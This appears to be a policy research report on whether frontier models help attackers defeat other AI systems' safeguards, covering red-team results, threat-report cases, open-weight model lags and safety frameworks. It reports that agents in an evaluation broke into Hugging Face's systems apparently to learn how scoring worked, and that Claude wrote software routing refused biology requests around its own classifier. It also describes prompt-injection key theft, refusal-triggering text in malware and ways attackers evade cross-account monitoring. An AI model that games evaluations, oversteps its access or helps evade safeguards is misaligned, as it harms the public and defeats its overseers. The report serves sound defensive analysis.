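None of these tests had the same team attack the same target both with and without a frontier model. They measure how hard the defences are to break, and their hours and success rates cannot be converted into uplift. Even if many participants in the bounty had consulted other models, it could not have measured uplift because it had no comparison group barred from using them.

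The testers also had an advantage and a disadvantage compared with ordinary attackers. eWeek reports that Anthropic had given government researchers non-public versions of its systems, internal security information and classifier data, which should let them work faster than an outsider. But AISI had only a short time with Fable 5, while a criminal may have months.

Uplift depends most on how much longer a novice would take than an expert. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a jailbreak like the one its expert found, but gives no estimate. FAR.AI found that skill matters even when much of the work is automated. For some models, attackers with real jailbreaking expertise found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A frontier model that could supply that expertise to a novice would give a large uplift, even if it never outperformed AISI's own team.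 Researchers could test this by giving two groups of novices the same target, the same number of hours and accounts subject to normal bans, and letting only one group use a frontier model.

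## Reports of AI used against AI safeguards outside the laboratory

AI companies and security firms publish threat reports on the criminals, spies and rival companies they catch misusing AI. These reports are the main public source on whether real attackers use AI to defeat other AI systems' safeguards, and so far they contain little evidence of it. In the closest cases, attackers targeted an AI system's safeguards, and some used AI for other parts of the operation, but nobody has established that an AI wrote the jailbreak or prompt injection.

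Press coverage often fails to distinguish between people jailbreaking a model by hand, AI agents breaking into ordinary software, and AI defeating another AI's safeguards. Only the last bears directly on whether frontier models are better at attacking AI systems, but there is far more evidence of the other two.

### Jailbreaks by hand

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a hacking group, UNC2814, that tried simple jailbreaks to get Gemini's help in finding flaws in routers and similar devices. The tracker's February edition described a China-based group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week. Its attempts to create tools that broke Google's rules triggered the safety systems, and Gemini did not comply.

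People can make serious progress in misusing a model without using another AI to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a team in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the team's requests. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

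Some of these jailbreaks are only partly automated. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and prompts it to choose the next tap, using fixed wording meant to get past Gemini's safety filters. The program delivers the jailbreak automatically, but no attacker model writes it or adapts it to Gemini's replies.

### AI agents against ordinary software

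In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Breaking into an AI company's computer systems is different from getting past another model's safeguards.

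Criminals and governments use AI for hacking too. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believes someone developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them in time. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) reports Google's November warning that attackers now use AI to identify the flaws a software update fixed and to build attacks on them without human involvement. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the change was in speed and scale, and the methods were not groundbreaking.

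One of Anthropic's cases looks more like an attack on a classifier. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and the agents rewrote the malware whenever a product detected it. But these products protect computers from malware rather than stop an AI model from giving harmful help, and an agent that is good at rewriting programs may not be good at jailbreaking.

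### The cases that come closest

Seven cases come closer to AI defeating another AI's safeguards. Anthropic reported five and Google reported two, one of which appears in CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it*. Several of the attackers stole API keys, which are credentials that let a customer's software use a model.

| Attacker | Target | Did the safeguard hold? | What followed | AI's part in the attack |
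|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | An AI vendor's test environment | No | Theft of API keys, then attacks on about 30 AI companies | AI agents did much of the hacking; author of the injection not stated |
| Several groups | Services that used LiteLLM, a gateway to many models | No | Theft of API keys | Not stated |
| UNC6780, a cybercrime group | AI security scanners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
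| An AI lab | Claude's protection of its private reasoning | Mostly | A larger campaign using the methods that had worked | Not stated |
| Unnamed | Gemini's protection of its private reasoning | Yes, according to Google | Google detected the attempt in real time | Not stated |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Claude Fable's cyber safeguards | Yes | Zhipu switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker | Not stated |
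| A platform for life scientists | Claude's biology classifier | Yes, for the original requests | The platform sent such requests to more permissive models | Claude wrote much of the code |

The GTG-50020 case is the most serious. The group used a prompt injection to extract credentials from the vendor's test environment, including API keys for several companies' models. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days, using the same method with small changes for each target. Anthropic does not report how many of those attacks succeeded.

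The group ran AI agents in parallel to find and exploit weaknesses, so a model could easily have written the injection or adapted it to each new target, though a person could have done so too. Even if a model wrote it, the group needed only one route that worked and might have found it without AI. The clearest benefit of AI was probably that the group could repeat the attack quickly.

GTG-50020 also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. This is some evidence that Anthropic's access controls worked. But the group never reached the model, so the failures are not evidence that the model's safeguards could withstand an AI attacker.

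UNC6780 added text to its malware so that AI scanners would refuse to inspect it, using the scanners' safeguards against the people they were meant to protect. Jailbreaks usually have the opposite aim, which is to stop a model from refusing. SecurityBrief adds that some of the malware used configuration files to get AI coding assistants to run the attackers' programs. Both techniques depend on text that an AI reads, but a person could write that text without AI.

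The attempts to extract private reasoning are borderline cases because the protections involved exist mainly to stop competitors from copying a model. The attackers wanted the reasoning for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The harm is less direct than with most jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without inheriting Claude's safeguards, even if the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects.

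The scale of these attempts suggests automation. The lab that attacked Claude tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. At one minute per request, a person would need 25 eight-hour days to write them. A language model could have written them much faster, but so could an ordinary program that combined a few dozen elements in different ways. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in the campaign against Gemini, and either method could have produced those too.

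In the biology case, Anthropic did find AI helping people get around a safeguard. Claude's classifier had blocked requests for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform whose developer had built software that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a new version of the software, which the developer had described to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals.

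Claude therefore helped people avoid its own safeguards by writing software rather than a jailbreak. Its help probably made little difference, since many programmers and less capable models could write software that sends a request elsewhere. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit documents about it that emphasised the loss of biological functions rather than the gain.

### Knowing who attacked and what wrote the attack

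Investigators can often identify an attacker without knowing what tools it used. Anthropic attributes several distillation campaigns to named Chinese companies with "high confidence". It had account records, payment details and network traffic, which would not necessarily show whether a person or a model wrote a particular prompt.

The text of an attack sometimes suggests that AI helped write it. Google was confident that AI had helped create the zero-day exploit because the code read like a textbook and included a made-up severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini and did not name another. A prompt injection can be just a few plain sentences, which gives investigators much less evidence.

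A company also sees only part of an attack that uses two models. Suppose someone runs an open-weight attacker model on their own computer and sends its prompts to Claude. Anthropic would see the prompts and Claude's replies, but not the model that wrote the prompts. If the attacker model were GPT-5.5 instead, OpenAI might see the prompts it wrote but not whether they worked. The two companies would have to compare records to reconstruct the attack.

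### Why so few cases are public

One explanation for the short list is that attackers do not need an AI to write their jailbreaks. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by security researchers at Cisco Talos, reports no sophisticated tricks. A brief reassurance from the user was usually enough to get a model to comply. One attacker whose model refused switched to a version without safeguards, which complied.

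Others respond to strong safeguards by using weaker models. A bird flu researcher who used Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve did all the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked it. Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help. Zhipu gave up on Fable, although it builds capable models and could have used one to attack Fable's safeguards. It may have tried that and failed, or found it easier to go elsewhere.

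This explanation does not cover anyone who needs an ability that only the best-protected models have.

Companies may also fail to detect AI-written attacks. Google describes tools that pool many accounts behind one connection, which can hide the pattern of a single user's requests. Other tools it describes open new accounts automatically. Stolen API keys make an attacker's requests look like those of the keys' owner. The biology platform used a service that kept no records of its customers' conversations. These methods all weaken monitoring across accounts, which is already less effective against attacks that need few tries.

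Criminals seem interested in automating jailbreaks. Bitsight, a security company that followed forums, code repositories and chat channels from July 2025 to July 2026, found users testing repeatable jailbreak workflows on several models. This is evidence of automated jailbreaking, but not necessarily of jailbreaks written by AI, because a simple script can resend prompts and record the results.

The third possibility is that companies detect such attacks and do not report them. They have a safety reason to keep quiet, since details of a successful jailbreak could help the next attacker, and a commercial one, since the news may put off customers. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so nobody can use them to estimate how common any kind of attack is. But if Anthropic had found an AI jailbreaking another company's model and could describe the case safely, that case would have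 been an obvious choice for a report on the most notable and novel threats.

Gaps in detection therefore seem more likely than gaps in reporting, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its Mythos models in the cases it investigated, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026. This may suggest that AI attackers were not routinely defeating the best safeguards, but only to the extent that Anthropic can detect such activity, which is in doubt. The finding also doesn't cover attackers' use of models released since then.

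### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful figure would be the number of accounts that each provider bans for automated jailbreak attempts, with AI-written attempts counted separately where the provider can identify them. A large number would show that attackers use automation and that published case studies leave most of it out, but a small one could mean either that few people try or that the provider misses most of those who do.

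Providers could distinguish these possibilities by testing their own monitoring. A red team would use an attacker model through ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who look for misuse, and count how many accounts the staff catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 20 accounts in a year for AI-written jailbreaks. The true number is probably about 25 if its staff catch 80% of the test accounts, but could be about 1,000 if they catch 2%. These estimates assume that real attackers are about as easy to catch as the red team, so the tests would need to include stolen keys and pooled accounts.

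Providers could also publish data on what people do after a refusal. People probably need an attacker model if many of them start sending large numbers of machine-written variations, but have little need for one if most rephrase the request once and get an answer, or switch to another model. Anthropic could see that Zhipu had changed its approach partly because Zhipu moved to an older Claude model. Following people who switch to another company's model would require the two companies to share records, which Anthropic says it already does in some cases.

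Companies already have a way to classify these incidents. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts attacks from a year of Anthropic's investigations using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Google's May report uses a similar catalogue for AI systems, which has an entry for jailbreaks. Google describes the technique under that entry but does not report the number of attempts, the success rate or how often a model wrote the jailbreak. With those three figures for each target model, outsiders could compare AI-written attempts with human-written ones, a comparison that a claim of real-world uplift needs.

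## What an attacker could use instead of a frontier model

Several of the attackers in those threat reports wrote their jailbreaks by hand, and others switched to a model with weaker safeguards. The other main options are published jailbreaks, simple automated search, and older or open-weight attacker models. A frontier attacker model provides uplift only to the extent that it outperforms these alternatives. Almost all of them work against a badly protected target, so a better attacker model adds little there, but they vary widely in how well they work against the best-protected targets.

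### People, published jailbreaks and automated search

Skilled people have the best record of defeating safeguards. By October 2025, AISI's experts had broken every system whose safeguards they tested, and they later broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, that work would cost $1,200, which many criminal groups could afford. Finding someone with the skill is harder, since even Anthropic's public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak.

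Published jailbreaks cost almost nothing. Of the 34 attack methods that Xu and colleagues list, 28 come with open code, and most need only ordinary customer access. Criminals also sell jailbreak prompts to each other, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A known weakness can save a lot of time, as it did when AISI's expert broke one model in ten minutes. But developers can read the same papers, and Xu and colleagues add that most attacks reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

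Simple attacks do much worse against well-protected models. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple attacks on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but FAR.AI found a similar divide among closed models. Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to break than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's automated attack was cheap even against strong classifiers, but it ran on accounts exempt from bans.

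Automation can still produce many narrow jailbreaks without a human expert. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, attacker models got more than 3,200 confirmed harmful replies from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but the most effective kind of attack worked on fewer than 9% of requests against each model. Someone who needs an answer to a particular question, and then to a series of follow-ups, would get much less from these attacks than one might expect from the total.

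### Older and open-weight models as attackers

An older closed model has several drawbacks for an attacker. Anthropic attacked Fable 5 with a copy of Opus 4.7 that had no refusal training, and it does not offer such copies to the public. The public version may refuse to attack. It also runs on the developer's computers, where monitoring could detect the attack before it reaches the target, and the developer can withdraw it at any time.

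An attacker could use an open-weight model instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's users, ban them or withdraw the model. People with the weights can also often reverse refusal training easily.

They can also be far cheaper. At advertised prices, running one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two. These tests involved computer networks rather than AI safeguards, but each developer's price for a given amount of text is the same for any subject.

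The largest open-weight models will not run on an ordinary home computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so most people would have to rent the hardware. The need to rent may not be much of an obstacle for long, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

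Two studies also provide direct evidence that open-weight models can attack well. DeepSeek-R1 came first on one of the two measures in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, and in *Claudini* an agent running on an open-weight model matched agents running on closed ones. The uplift from a frontier model depends heavily on how far the best open-weight attacker lags behind the best closed one. If the lag is small, access to a frontier model provides little uplift to anyone who can run the open-weight model.

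### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding the first closed model that an open-weight model matches but does not beat, and counting the months since the closed model's release. AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks and with longer simulated attacks on company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with American models on cyber and general tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, used an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general benchmarks.

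| Estimate | Open-weight model and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
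| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general benchmarks | 3 months |

(The CAISI lags come from the release dates of the models that CAISI judged similar to GLM-5.2.)

Part of the spread comes from when the lag is measured, because an open-weight model falls one day further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Timing also affects Epoch's cyber estimate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). GLM-5.3 came out in August, so it was four or five months behind at release. That is within AISI's range, so the two cyber estimates are not evidence that open-weight models lost ground between the summer and October. AISI had measured a lag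 of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models have probably caught up somewhat over the longer period.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. If so, estimates based on public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models lag.

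Developers can also change one ability without changing the rest. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. So although the model is three months behind frontier models on general benchmarks, it could be much further behind in hacking.

### Why the lag in attacking safeguards may be different

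None of these estimates come from tests of how well a model attacks another AI's safeguards. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and the lag in attacking safeguards could be shorter or longer for several reasons.

It is not clear which benchmark to use to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models as attackers. Panfilov and colleagues found that jailbreaking success correlated most closely with social science exam scores, while the later study of agent swarms linked prompt injection to cybersecurity skill. If both are right, an open-weight model could be three months behind the frontier at jailbreaking and seven months behind at prompt injection.

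OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 into a much better attacker, GPT-Red, and somebody with enough money could try the same with an open-weight model. A model that is half a year behind on every public benchmark might then be ahead at this one task. The lag could also be longer than it appears, because companies can train attackers privately and, as Raschka points out, may have reached the published scores earlier with models they kept to themselves. But outsiders can't use those models unless they steal them, so for most attackers the relevant lag is the one behind public models.

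Even where attack ability does follow general ability, a lag of several months may make only a small difference to the success rate. Suppose an open-weight attacker scores 88% on MMLU-Pro and a closed one scores 90%, a difference of about 0.2 in log-odds. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, the slope of the line for a typical target was between 1.45 and 1.73. With a slope in that range, if the open-weight attacker succeeds on 50% of requests, the closed one would succeed on 57% to 59%. If the open-weight attacker succeeds on 5%, the closed one would succeed on about 7%. The true gain could be larger, because the slopes come from much weaker models and scores this close to the maximum may hide real differences between the two attackers. Measuring it would require running the best open-weight and closed attackers against the same well-protected target.

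### When an attacker needs no jailbreak at all

Instead of trying to get past a model's safeguards, someone who wants help with a harmful task can give the task to an open-weight model whose safeguards are weak or missing.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes these fixes in its code some time before they reach users. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords. Closed models have safeguards to stop this kind of work, but the experiment did not use a protected model, so no jailbreak was needed.

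The built-in refusals of open-weight models don't seem to hinder attackers much either. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the model would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

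An attacker still has reason to target the protected model in three situations. The first is when open-weight models can't do the task yet. On Epoch's cyber index, the best closed models scored 171 in October, compared with 160 for the open-weight GLM-5.3, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. A jailbroken closed model would probably keep most of that advantage, because Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the strongest models' performance only slightly.

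That advantage is temporary. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, described it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and let only trusted defenders use it. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. An attacker willing to wait about five months could therefore download a model with these abilities instead of having to get past Anthropic's access controls.

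In the second situation, waiting would ruin the attack. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so some of the flaws an attacker could have exploited in April will be gone by the time an open-weight model can find them. A jailbreak of a frontier model is therefore most valuable just after the model comes out. It matters less for a task that stays equally useful to the attacker over time, such as producing a dangerous pathogen, because a patient attacker loses nothing by waiting for an open-weight model. Developers can try to make that wait longer by removing dangerous material from a model's training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

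In the third case, the attacker wants something only the target has. Someone who uses prompt injection against an office assistant wants the victim's emails or money, which no other model can supply. Likewise, a company that wants to copy Claude's private reasoning can only get it from Claude. An open-weight model may help to write these attacks, but it can't replace the target. The usual argument that attackers will use an unprotected model therefore applies to jailbreaks but hardly at all to prompt injection.

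### Whether frontier models agree to attack

A frontier model doesn't help an attacker if it refuses their requests. Developers publish refusal rates for requests about hacking or biology, but no one seems to have published how often a closed frontier model refuses to attack another model's safeguards.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-tuned models tested refused to act as attackers, so the researchers used models from the Qwen-3 family. Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusal training for the same reason. But Hagendorff and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini to attack other models, and Jain and colleagues did the same with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although refusals may have lowered some of their scores. Whether a model refuses evidently depends on the model and the request, and models that attack in a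 research exercise might refuse in other circumstances.

OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoid refusals in their own tests by using attacker models without refusal training. This measures how dangerous the underlying ability is, but overstates what a member of the public could get from the same model. If the attacker model refuses, an outsider would have to jailbreak it first. People who can do that need its help least, unless the target is much better protected than the attacker model.

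Terms of use add little protection by themselves. A developer can forbid customers to attack AI safeguards without permission, but breaching a contract will not deter someone planning a crime. The rule does give the developer clear grounds for closing the account. It may deter honest researchers more than criminals, because researchers have reputations to lose and may avoid useful tests unless the developer has given permission.

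Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Accepting submissions does not in itself give researchers a model that will write them.

Trusted access goes further by requiring organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting software. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These arrangements are mainly for people who defend software, and a bank allowed to scan its own code may not be allowed to attack chatbots. But if models that are better at cybersecurity are also better at defeating other models' safeguards, registration also keeps some of the best potential attacker models from the public until an open-weight model catches up. Zhipu also began by giving GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, but it released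 the weights to everyone after two weeks of safety evaluation.

### Uplift for different attackers

How much a frontier model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's alternatives, which are very different for a novice and a criminal group. In the table below, the uplift column is inferred from the measurements in the last column. Both columns concern getting past safeguards, not what the attacker does afterwards.

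| Attacker | Best alternative | Likely uplift from a frontier attacker model (inferred) | Related evidence (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Published jailbreaks | Small against weak safeguards, possibly large against strong ones | For some models, skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests |
| Skilled individual | Own expertise, plus an open-weight model | Moderate, mainly in time saved | AISI's experts needed hours for a universal jailbreak of well-protected models |
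| Well-funded group | Hired experts and a specially trained open-weight attacker | Small in most cases | GPT-Red beat an ordinary GPT-5.5 that had the same tools |

The uplift for novices is the most uncertain. It could be large because the gap between novices and experts is large, but only if the model agrees to help and can make up for what the novice doesn't know. The attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' and Carlini and colleagues' experiments relied on guidance from experts, though newer models may need less. Criminals also may not be able to make good use of the AI they already have. One security expert told Axios that the skill needed to expand attacks greatly with AI "has not caught up with the desire to do so". The expert was talking about malware and exploits, but a novice who can't get a working program out of an unprotected model is unlikely to do much better with a jailbroken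 one.

A model would mainly save a skilled individual time. An ordinary GPT-5.5 at least matched the human attacks in OpenAI's test, so it could plausibly do some of the routine work. It is unknown whether an open-weight model would save nearly as much time.

A frontier model probably gives a well-funded group little uplift, because the group can buy most of the same help elsewhere. Registration rules may not stop such a group from using the frontier model either, since it may be able to get access with stolen keys or through a front company. But it is also the most likely to want something that only the best-protected models can do, and to have the staff to use it. A few extra percentage points of success could matter more to this group than a tenfold improvement would to a novice who doesn't know how to use the answers.

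## What safety frameworks and governments cover now

Developers routinely test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or hack a computer, but they give much less attention to whether it could help someone defeat another company's safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required protections. The European Union and California also have rules. None of these five documents has a separate category for defeating other AI systems' safeguards, though some of their categories come close to covering it.

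### The nearest categories

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit the EU and California rules, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach.

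| Document | Nearest categories | Would they cover attacks on another AI's safeguards? | Testing of the developer's own safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research; misaligned AI | Possibly, if the attack significantly helps someone get a weapon | Developers should make a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat them |
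| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Cybersecurity; undermining safeguards | Possibly under cybersecurity; the other category concerns safeguards on the model itself | Suggested checks include automated and expert red-teaming |
| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | Cyber; harmful manipulation | Possibly under cyber; manipulation concerns people | The company assesses how robust they are |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Possibly under cyber offence, or as an extra risk that the developer identifies | They must hold up under pressure such as jailbreaking |
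| SB 53, September 2025 | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyber-attacks; evading control | Only if the attacker model contributes to a catastrophe of a listed kind | Developers must describe how they assess them and use outside testers |

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, although Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills. The research threshold may be the closest fit for a model that invents new jailbreaks, but such a model could jailbreak every chatbot on the market and still fall far short of it. A model reaches that threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by helping to double the pace of AI progress.

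The lower weapons threshold is a better fit. It applies to models that can significantly help people with basic technical training create or obtain such weapons. If Claude jailbroke another company's model for someone who then got working instructions from it, Claude would arguably have given significant help, since the wording doesn't limit help to teaching chemistry and biology. But Anthropic decides which evaluations to run, and the policy doesn't mention help given by jailbreaking another model.

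OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach the "high" level for cybersecurity by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A prompt injection that steals a company's emails would fit that description fairly well, since the victim loses the same data as in an ordinary hack. The term "exploitation" fits less well when a user talks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question.

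The framework also lists "undermining safeguards" as a research category, a lower tier for risks that OpenAI is still studying. This category concerns a model that works against the safeguards placed on it, for example by colluding with the model that monitors it. It does not cover a model that writes jailbreaks for a customer to use against a competitor's product.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria, a reason the blogger thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good jailbreakers rely on persuasion, so a persuasion test might have given some indirect warning of a model's ability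 to jailbreak others. But OpenAI's original category covered persuading people, and a model that is good at that may not be equally good at persuading other models.

Google DeepMind and the EU have categories for manipulation, but these are also about people. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, reports that the latest version merged the company's domains for misalignment and AI research. It criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind would therefore largely decide for itself whether skill at attacking other models counts as a cyber capability. The EU's Code is more open-ended because it asks developers to look for serious risks beyond the four it names, so a developer worried about attacker models could add them without waiting for an amendment.

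SB 53 covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. If an attacker model jailbreaks a target model to get that help, the target provides the expertise, and lawyers could argue about whether the attacker model contributed enough for the law to apply to it.

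The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A jailbreak on a public website might therefore be excluded, but a jailbreak would not be excluded just because any open-weight model could write it. This differs from the usual way of measuring uplift, which includes open-weight models among the main alternatives for comparison.

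Strong attacker models may still trigger protections because of their other abilities. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the top level for cybersecurity. If models that are good at prompt injection also tend to be good at hacking, as the study of agent swarms suggests, a cybersecurity test will catch many of the best attackers. It could miss a model with special training like GPT-Red's, or one that is mainly good at jailbreaking.

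These categories can change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel weapons to match the danger more closely (Anthropic, 2026). Companies can add a category quickly, but people disagree about whether they should.

### Testing safeguards against better attackers

A developer can have a duty to protect its own model from AI attackers but no duty to check whether that model can attack other AI systems. The frameworks cover protection much more extensively than this kind of check.

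Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of models past the lower weapons threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams can't reliably get around their safeguards. For novel weapons and automated research, the argument should also cover well-resourced groups. Anthropic expects to meet the lower standard but doesn't promise to follow all of its recommendations if other companies ignore them. These arguments depend on what tools attackers have, so a developer's argument could fail if someone releases a much better attacker model, even though the developer's own model has not changed.

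Anthropic has also tested its safeguards against an automated attacker. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a jailbreak finder at least as good as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic ran the system on eight questions from earlier bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, testing each question against three generations of those classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took between 24 and 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

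The human baseline here is tougher than in OpenAI's test of GPT-Red, where the 13% was probably an average over many people's attacks. The result is strong evidence that automation can now compete with skilled people against real classifiers. However, the 24 pairings involve only eight questions, so they provide less evidence than 24 pairings on separate questions would. Anthropic doesn't report how it decided who won, what the search cost, which models the system used, or whether the system had inside information about the classifiers. It plans to publish more.

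Those details matter because the result alone is not enough to show that a frontier model was responsible. AISI's automated attack succeeded because of its algorithm, and Anthropic's may have too. Running the same system with a weaker model would help settle the question. If that version also won most of the pairings, the concern would be the software, and restricting access to frontier models would do little to stop outsiders from building a similar system.

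Anthropic's policy lists this kind of red-teaming among its preparations for automated research. In its current safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its models could reach the level of automated research as soon as early 2027. The roadmap also sets a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, a monitoring system that investigates suspected attacks across many users with little or no human involvement. The first version will look for cyber-attacks on some of Anthropic's products. Such a system could help catch attackers who spread their work over many accounts.

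### Tests of models as attackers

Anthropic's automated system and GPT-Red are tools for finding weaknesses in their developers' own products. Neither result is a capability evaluation of a model about to be released. The system card results in earlier sections measure how well a new model resists attack. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5, for example, Opus 4.7 was always the attacker, so the result can't show whether Fable 5 would be a more dangerous attacker.

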